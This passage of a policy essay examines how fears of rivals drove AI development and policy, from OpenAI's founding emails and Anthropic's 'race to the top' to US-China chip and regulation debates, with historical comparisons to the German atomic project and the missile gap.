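Later writers in the same circle worried more that governments would join the race than that they would ban AI. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* suggests that publicity might lead governments to start racing sooner, leaving less time for safety research. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI from being created. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then create it first. An informal discussion at one academy is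 weak evidence of what a government would do, but it gives some reason to doubt that the US would ban AI.

The Institute's own researchers gave reasons for such a race. Carl Shulman (2011) noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI progress suddenly became very fast, he argued, a similar lead would let one country secure a monopoly on military power far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly.

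A group that fears a careless builder can also try to make that builder more careful. In 2001 the Singularity Institute told supporters that it was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. A decade later Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, summarised the Singularity Institute's case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*: the first powerful AGI would decide humanity's future, so its designers needed a theory of how to make it friendly. That conclusion supports research on the theory, whoever ends up using it, but the Singularity Institute needed a further argument to show that it should build the AGI itself.

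### OpenAI's case against Google

In 2015 the feared rival was Google, which seemed well ahead and had bought DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010. On 25 May Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he would prefer "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

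Altman moved straight on to recruitment, and thought they could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed that the technology should belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the staff received pay like that of a start-up. He did not explain why Google would be a bad winner, and Musk did not need persuading. Musk replied that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation", and OpenAI opened that December.

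The later emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI. OpenAI released some in its own defence, and others came out as court exhibits, so both sides chose what to show. But the emails were written before the quarrel and record what the founders said to each other when they wanted money or staff. In one of the exhibits listed in The Tech Emails Files, Altman wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which committed the new laboratory to beating its rivals.

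The founders also planned a safeguard. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that employment contracts would refer to the rule. The rule would have governed release, but not how quickly the laboratory built the technology.

In a February 2016 exchange in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Greg Brockman, who was running OpenAI day to day, to offer recruits more money. He argued that DeepMind would win unless OpenAI hired the best people, and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same month Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years.

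By September 2017 the founders were arguing about who should control OpenAI. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and therefore objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* attributes the phrase to Musk, but it comes from this letter to him. The founding argument, "better us than them", was weak because it depended on who "we" were, and within two years the founders no longer trusted one another to control AGI.

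The race also made taking part more expensive. Musk later wrote that the effort needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these donations would not have covered one month of spending at $2 billion a year. If OpenAI had to keep up with Google, it could not remain the charity that Altman had described in his first email. It created a profit-making arm in 2019.

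### The "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017

According to *The New Yorker*, as cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017, while OpenAI was short of money, of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official came to believe that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

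Two other retellings of the *New Yorker* report add details. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme. Somatirtha writes in *Did Sam Altman Mislead US Officials* that when officials pressed Altman for proof, he answered, "I've heard things."

These accounts all depend on what officials remembered years later about private meetings. Transformer, which is critical of race rhetoric, does not name the official it quotes and includes no reply from OpenAI. The official was also judging Altman's motive. Robert Cooper, by contrast, was describing his own when he admitted using Japan to sway Congress. Altman may have believed a rumour. China did publish a national plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but a public industrial plan is very different from a crash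 programme to build AGI.

If the report is accurate, Altman had used the phrase "Manhattan Project" in 2015 for what he wanted to build, and two years later used it for what he said China was building. The rival had changed from Google to China, which was more likely to interest intelligence officials, but the proposed response was still to fund OpenAI. Most of the funding eventually came from Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion, according to Transformer.

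### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

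This promise meant that OpenAI no longer had to be first. If rivals believed it, they would have less reason to cut back on testing to stay ahead of OpenAI, because OpenAI would help a careful rival that was in the lead.

The Charter's promise has large gaps, however. It applies only to a project that OpenAI considers safe and well-intentioned, which left OpenAI free to race against a rival it distrusted. Its founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted Google. The Charter named no outside judge and no test of whether a project was safety-conscious. The suggested trigger also depends on a forecast that experts could dispute for the whole two years. After 2019, OpenAI also had investors who would lose money if it stopped competing.

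The Charter also argued that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic later based its own case for staying in front on a similar claim.

### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI to found another AI laboratory. Transformer describes them as alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's head of research, became Anthropic's chief executive.

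In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained why safety research might require building frontier models. It expected that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and it argued that some safety methods work only on large models. For example, a model can be made to criticise and correct its own answers, but a weak model does this badly. It argued that safety researchers therefore need access to models near the frontier. Training these models is expensive, and a company can fund it by selling them. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research requiring large models might speed up a dangerous technology, but said that excessive caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

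Amodei calls the other half of the case a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice, customers and prospective employees notice, and competitors copy it to avoid looking worse. One of his examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it before it had any commercial use, and he says other companies followed.

Unlike the argument in Altman's 2015 email, this one works even if Anthropic does not finish first. Anthropic only has to stay close enough to the leaders for them to care what it does, but that means roughly matching their spending and releasing products that customers prefer. A company that paused for a year to run more tests might set a good example but then lose the standing that made others pay attention. Amodei also uses the older argument about countries, warning in a passage quoted by Transformer that China "could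 surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

### What another entrant changes

All these founders relied on the claim that someone would build AGI anyway. For any one laboratory this may well be true, since its withdrawal would not stop the others. But if ten laboratories each reason this way, together they make the prediction come true. Even if AGI is coming regardless, a new competitor may make it arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

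Suppose an existing laboratory has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10 percent chance. If the newcomer has an even chance of winning the race, its entry lowers the overall risk to 15 percent. But if the added competition leads both laboratories to test less, and each one's risk rises by eight points, the overall risk becomes 23 percent, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. In this example, entry reduces the risk only if competition adds less than five points to each laboratory's risk. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real laboratory.

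Founders who feared one AI laboratory started others. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they feared Google, and OpenAI researchers left to start Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and OpenAI complained that he had "started a competitor". Paige Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman both thought AI could wipe out humanity, and were therefore racing each other to build a superintelligent AI that shared human interests. Former OpenAI leaders also founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Some of these companies would probably exist without fear of a rival, because by 2023 investors could see how much money there was in AI.

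There is also some evidence that OpenAI, which was founded to keep AGI out of Google's hands, made Google move faster. Google had a conversational model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had not opened it to the general public. It announced a competing chatbot, Bard, the following February. The timing suggests that Google was responding to ChatGPT, though it might have released a chatbot eventually anyway.

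The best evidence for a race to the top, in which companies copy a rival's safety practices, is the spread of policies that link stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and an outside research group had helped to develop the idea. Companies can also weaken a policy after others have copied it.

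Anthropic trained a version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. The delay gave its researchers some months with the model and perhaps postponed the rush to build chatbots, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT that autumn. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and those already public had narrowed.

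In 2026 about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter that they included senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Their request for government help suggests that they did not expect one company's good example to slow the others, though people who defend entering the field can fairly argue that such a statement carries more weight because cautious people work in these laboratories.

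## The race with China as an argument in American policy

American executives and officials began to warn in 2017 that China might win a race for AI. They have since used the warning to argue for larger military budgets, faster building permits, an end to state AI laws, and both stricter and looser limits on chip exports. Transformer traced this history in a 2026 article on Silicon Valley and Washington, which draws on a longer paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The finished paper appears to be *When the Chips Are Down*, which Rendall and colleagues cite.

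Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses this in the article, which also names the foundation among the groups that seem to have shaped American chip policy. The article is hostile to race talk, but most of its evidence is testimony, advertisements and filings that anyone can check.

### Military budgets and the 2021 commission

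The alarm began in 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation. He was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of a "real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that American companies would fall behind them if Congress restricted work on facial recognition. Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

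Defence suppliers wanted government money rather than freedom from regulation. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. DARPA had made a similar comparison with Japan when it proposed its Strategic Computing programme. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to armed forces, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. In the same period, Scale won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense and Palantir contracts worth up to $10 billion.

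The department's own request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31 percent a year before inflation. Bloomberg Government's figure of $5 billion for 2020 evidently included more kinds of work. The department's request grew faster than the rate Michael Wallace associated with arms races, though his test used whole military budgets and AI was a small part of one. The companies were only partly responsible for the increase. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, was already urging technology firms to work with the military because of China's ambitions.

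In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commission's chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and many of its members came from industry. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties with commercial AI suppliers and tighter controls on the export of chip-making equipment.

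### Restricting chips in order to reach AGI first

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and the United States and its allies have near-monopolies on many steps in making the chips. According to a *WIRED* report that Transformer cites, the controls were largely the work of a few people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown centre that counted race language in the press, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and then worked at Schmidt's commission.

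The chip controls came a month before ChatGPT, so excitement over chatbots cannot explain them. But senior officials worried more about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Someone who believes this should want American companies to hurry and Chinese companies to go without chips. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls this "maximum acceleration, paired with maximum denial", and doubts parts of the reasoning. If AGI is decades away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

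Officials seem to have meant what they said about China. *Axios* reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials had been "unusually blunt in private" and that every background conversation came back to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the passage at length. The passage's closing claim that nothing else mattered is the reporters' paraphrase, and they also wrote that the officials had talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs.

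Dario Amodei proposed a version of the same strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A group of allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping the best chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming democracies. Countries that refused would face an alliance with a superior, AI-equipped military.

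Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. He extrapolated growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that copies of it could then do AI research, fitting a decade of progress into about a year. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise this and try to catch up, partly by theft, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

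Aschenbrenner supplied all five parts of a race frame, including a long list of demands. He wanted a trillion-dollar programme to build computers and power stations, much stricter security at AI laboratories, and eventually a government project to build superintelligence. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, reasoning that a country two years ahead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, whereas a country two months ahead would have to rush. This argument works only if the leader slows down, which may be hard for a government that has described the contest for years as a matter of survival.

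### DeepSeek, Scale AI's advertisement and OpenAI's requests

DeepSeek released R1, its answer to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. On the same day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the president had been right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" without anyone asking whether China would do the same. R1 gave the administration a new way to defend the decision, though the timing means it can hardly have caused it.

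The next day Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", above a scannable code linking to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had attended the inauguration, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI, became Trump's science adviser.

The administration then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals on 13 March. The document opened by quoting Trump's order on America's "global dominance" in AI, then described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI judged R1 to be at best on par with several American models, but treated it as proof that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document. OpenAI used China to argue for all five of its main proposals, which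 the table compares with the plan the White House published in July.

| Subject | OpenAI's argument about China | OpenAI's request | The July plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | States can enforce their laws on American companies more easily than on Chinese ones | A federal law overriding state rules on frontier models, with voluntary federal testing | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funds |
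| Exports | China will spread its own AI through foreign aid and infrastructure deals | Keep chips from China and sell more freely to friendly countries | Tighter chip controls, and packages of American AI for allies |
| Copyright | Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work whatever the law says | Protect American companies' right to do so as fair use | No mention |
| Infrastructure | Investment will otherwise go to projects that China backs | Faster permits, tax credits and government guarantees | Exemptions from environmental review, and federal land for data centres |
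| Government use | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and army | Faster security approval and purchasing | Frontier models for federal employees whose work could benefit |

China matters more to some of these requests than to others. Selling American AI to countries that might otherwise buy Chinese systems responds directly to a competitor. But OpenAI would have had a large financial interest in the copyright request even if no Chinese company existed. It wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". That leaves out the option of American companies paying for licences, which would raise their costs without denying them the data.

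OpenAI stated that most of the proposals came from an economic programme it had already published, and that the copyright section updated that programme. Robert Kahn did something similar at DARPA in 1983, when he changed the rival in his draft but kept much the same technology. Companies normally keep asking for what they want and choose the reason their audience cares about most. The White House (2025) received more than 10,000 comments, and the president had already promised deregulation, so the overlap in the table does not show that OpenAI changed the plan.

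### The 2025 Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) used the race to justify its whole programme. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, compared it to the space race and wrote that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Such a race has no fixed end, because a country can have the largest ecosystem one year and lose that position later. The plan nevertheless promised victory, and the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quoted Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, praising the plan's "mission to win the AI race".

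The administration also used China to explain particular measures. It noted that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly expanded its grid, and therefore proposed relaxing environmental rules for data centres and keeping existing power stations open. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had earlier told Fox Business in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* that he thought the United States was ahead in talent and chips but that China's authoritarian system had let it move quickly on energy.

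The *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025) combined deregulation with safety measures, including a proposed DARPA programme on interpretability and ways of keeping AI systems under control. The White House reasoned that the armed forces could not use AI fully in dangerous situations until they could predict what it would do. It also wanted government experts to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposed that institutions with federal research funding be required to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. A government that says it is racing can therefore still fund safety research, at least when the research makes the technology more useful to it.

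### Selling chips in order to spread American technology

The plan called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, including checks on where chips end up, and for new controls on parts for chip-making machines. It also called for exporting complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American alliance. These aims are compatible as long as the customers are allies, and the dispute is over whether to sell to China itself.

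Biden's officials had wanted to stop China from reaching AGI first. On that view, every advanced chip in a Chinese data centre brings China closer to a permanent victory. Sacks, by contrast, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that without American chips, Chinese developers would build their own, which Chinese companies would eventually sell everywhere. He therefore thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American hardware. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology.

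Whether America should sell chips to China depends heavily on when one expects AGI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" that events had "effectively proven wrong". If he is right and no decisive moment is near, market share may matter more than delaying Chinese laboratories by a few months. If AGI is close, the sales could help China in the years that decide the race. The choice also depends on whether Chinese buyers would keep relying on Nvidia. They might buy its chips for now and still develop their own, and America would then get neither the delay nor a lasting market.

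The administration moved towards selling chips to China. It let Nvidia resume sales there of the H20, which the company had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. On 9 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 there, with a 25 percent fee on every sale. Babic and Wong (2026) report that many American politicians, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of "selling out" national security. Five months earlier his own plan had described denying advanced computing to adversaries as a matter of national security. Both sides want to beat China, so a government cannot choose between their policies on the basis of the race alone.

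Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change to business interests, arguing that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking abroad. It adds that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay on QOSHE, disputes the premise, shared by the two sides, that there is a single finish line and a single victor.

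### Campaigns against regulation

In 2023 and 2024 the Senate heard from AI companies about how it might regulate them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* finds that industry witnesses linked light regulation with American values, and that several senators then made the same link. One company head warned the Senate against copying China. That warning can mislead, because requiring safety tests by law does not move the United States towards China's system of government, and China's own AI rules could as easily be evidence that regulation and rapid progress are compatible.

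SB 1047, which the California legislature debated in 2024, was the first American proposal to make AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to write to their representatives. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked.

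In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said America would lose the race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its head, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Fifty sets of rules might well be expensive to follow, but one strict federal law would solve that problem as well as having no law would. OpenAI had asked for federal rules to replace the states', but wanted participation to be voluntary for companies.

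The companies and their founders then put money into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that can spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two committees, one for California and one for state elections elsewhere.

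By 2026 some lobbyists were saying that their opponents were helping China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to stop Americans from building data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". The race argument becomes very hard to answer when its supporters treat disagreement as a sign of foreign influence.

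In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) identifies three claims on which the case against regulation depends: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away. He rejects all three. His best evidence against lasting leads is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Advocates of deregulation could reply that a two percent gap leaves no room for delay. That would justify hurrying if whoever led at some particular moment won everything, but otherwise the narrowing gap suggests that the next lead will disappear as quickly as the last one. Abiri's argument that regulation often helps innovation is weaker, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental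 rules.

### The advocates' case and their interests

The advocates worry most about what kind of government will control a powerful technology. OpenAI told the White House that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data to the state on demand, and that the Communist Party could force the company to alter its models to cause harm. A country that built its hospitals or power grid on such models would be taking a serious risk. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that some authoritarian governments had used AI to improve their armed forces, intelligence work and surveillance, to obtain foreign data and to produce propaganda. The advocates think that slowing down in America would leave the technology to a government with fewer scruples and do little for safety.

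Many of them also stand to gain. Scale AI and Palantir sell to the Pentagon, Nvidia sells chips, and OpenAI would save money if the government protected its use of copyrighted work. Chip controls handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

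None of this shows that anyone is lying. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after he published his essays, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to keep promoting his forecast, but someone who sincerely believed the forecast would have made the same investments. Showing insincerity would take an admission like Robert Cooper's, that he used Japan to win votes while thinking it was far behind. The nearest equivalent for China is an intelligence official's conclusion that Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project" was a sales pitch, but that was a listener's opinion, not an admission. The *Axios* report suggests sincerity, since Biden's officials seemed more worried about China in private than in public, although officials also talk to reporters to persuade them.

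The argument also came from outside industry. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks find that the framing comes largely from state officials and policy commentators who see AI as central to national security. Some of the research behind chip controls came from CSET and RAND, neither of which sells chips. Open Philanthropy funded both, and it had also made a $30 million grant to OpenAI and had close links with Anthropic. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. That helps people who believe in the threat as much as people who use it, and their motives are not evidence of whether China is in fact pursuing the same goal.

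### Race language in China

Chinese officials also talk about competition in AI. The 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to give China a first-mover advantage. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, urged the government's main advisory body to treat AGI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Zhu's proposal resembles Altman's and Aschenbrenner's, and his institute could expect to benefit if the government agreed.

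This language seems less common in China than in Washington, at least in discussions of AGI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through economies over decades. AI+, the country's main programme for using AI, does not mention AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do talk about building it, but Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that he does not see an "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was running "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient.

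Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Zhu's proposal is an exception. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may yet feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

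Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about "global dominance" and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

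## How accurately rivals have been judged

Japan's Fifth Generation project was fairly easy to judge because ICOT announced its targets and received foreign visitors. Cooper and Kahn could go to Japan and conclude that it was behind. Outsiders have had much less information about other rivals. American officials and scientists greatly overestimated Germany's atomic project and the Soviet missile force of 1961, but the Soviet atomic bomb came in 1949, years before they expected it. These mistakes had similar causes, some of which also affect judgements about Chinese AI.

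### What outsiders can see

An outsider can study a rival's announced plans, budgets and published research, as well as intelligence from spies and sensors. Plans are easy to obtain, but governments write them partly for show. Budgets are a better guide to priorities, although countries categorise their spending differently. Published research shows what a laboratory has achieved, but governments often stop publication once the work has military value. Intelligence fills some of the gaps, but it is usually fragmentary.

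Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described the difficulty of estimating Soviet missile numbers in a draft briefing note of February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The United States had learned a good deal about the range, guidance and warhead of the main Soviet missile by monitoring test flights, but the evidence on how many the Soviet Union had built and deployed was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no number, but felt he had to because the missile was the one threat that the United States could not counter. Analysts can decline to guess about minor weapons, so their least reliable estimates may be of the weapons people fear most.

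Fear also affects which estimate people use. Suppose analysts see a 10 percent chance that a rival has 500 missiles and a 90 percent chance that it has 10, which gives an expected number of 59. A general may sensibly prepare for 500, because being unprepared would be disastrous. But a politician who announces that the rival has 500 missiles is probably wrong.

### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" possible, though they might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*). The physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write the letter. As evidence about Germany, Einstein reported that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that a Berlin institute with a link to a senior German official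 was repeating American experiments. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep the government in touch with the physicists, press for a supply of uranium ore and help find money for experiments.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote in a memo that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans planned to have their own. Compton had seen no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and had started earlier, which was reasonable in 1942 and also supported his request to speed up the American work. He was right that German physicists understood the possibilities, but German officials thought a bomb would take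 an immense effort, and at about the time of Compton's memo they decided not to give it priority.

Germany continued with a small research programme on reactors. Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, later estimated that it had cost about a thousandth of the $2 billion the Americans spent, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off*. His team had wrongly rejected graphite for its reactors and depended on heavy water, which was slow and expensive to produce. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, notes that historians still disagree about whether the Germans wanted a bomb or only a source of power. Compton's forecast was wrong in either case, because Germany never built the industry that a bomb required.

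By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. British agents could easily follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of large factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But in January 1944 he wrote that he could not accept this as final while reports suggested that Germany had enough raw material. His caution made sense in a war against Hitler, but hardly any evidence could have met his standard while Germany was still fighting.

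Other officials gradually changed their language. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense. Groves had set up the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize documents and question scientists. By November its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring.

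The Germans had misjudged the Americans just as badly. Bernstein and Cassidy write that the leading German physicists, whom the Allies had interned, believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945. The Americans had therefore hurried to beat a rival that did not think anyone else was close. *What Did the Nazis Know About the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes conversations in which Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium, and then suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities.

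Work on the bomb continued after the rival disappeared. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to make sure that Hitler could not use a bomb unopposed. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

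Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the project because they feared Germany, but by 1944 they had other reasons to finish it. When he asked why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought all these groups together were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat published this account forty years later, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone at Los Alamos, so it is not a survey of opinion there. But CERN Courier also reports that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

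### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then produced joint national estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy, and any agency could dissent from them.

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBM strength |
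|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | National estimate | Up to 500 missiles possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | National estimate | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | National estimate | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | National estimate | 10–25 launchers at that time |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

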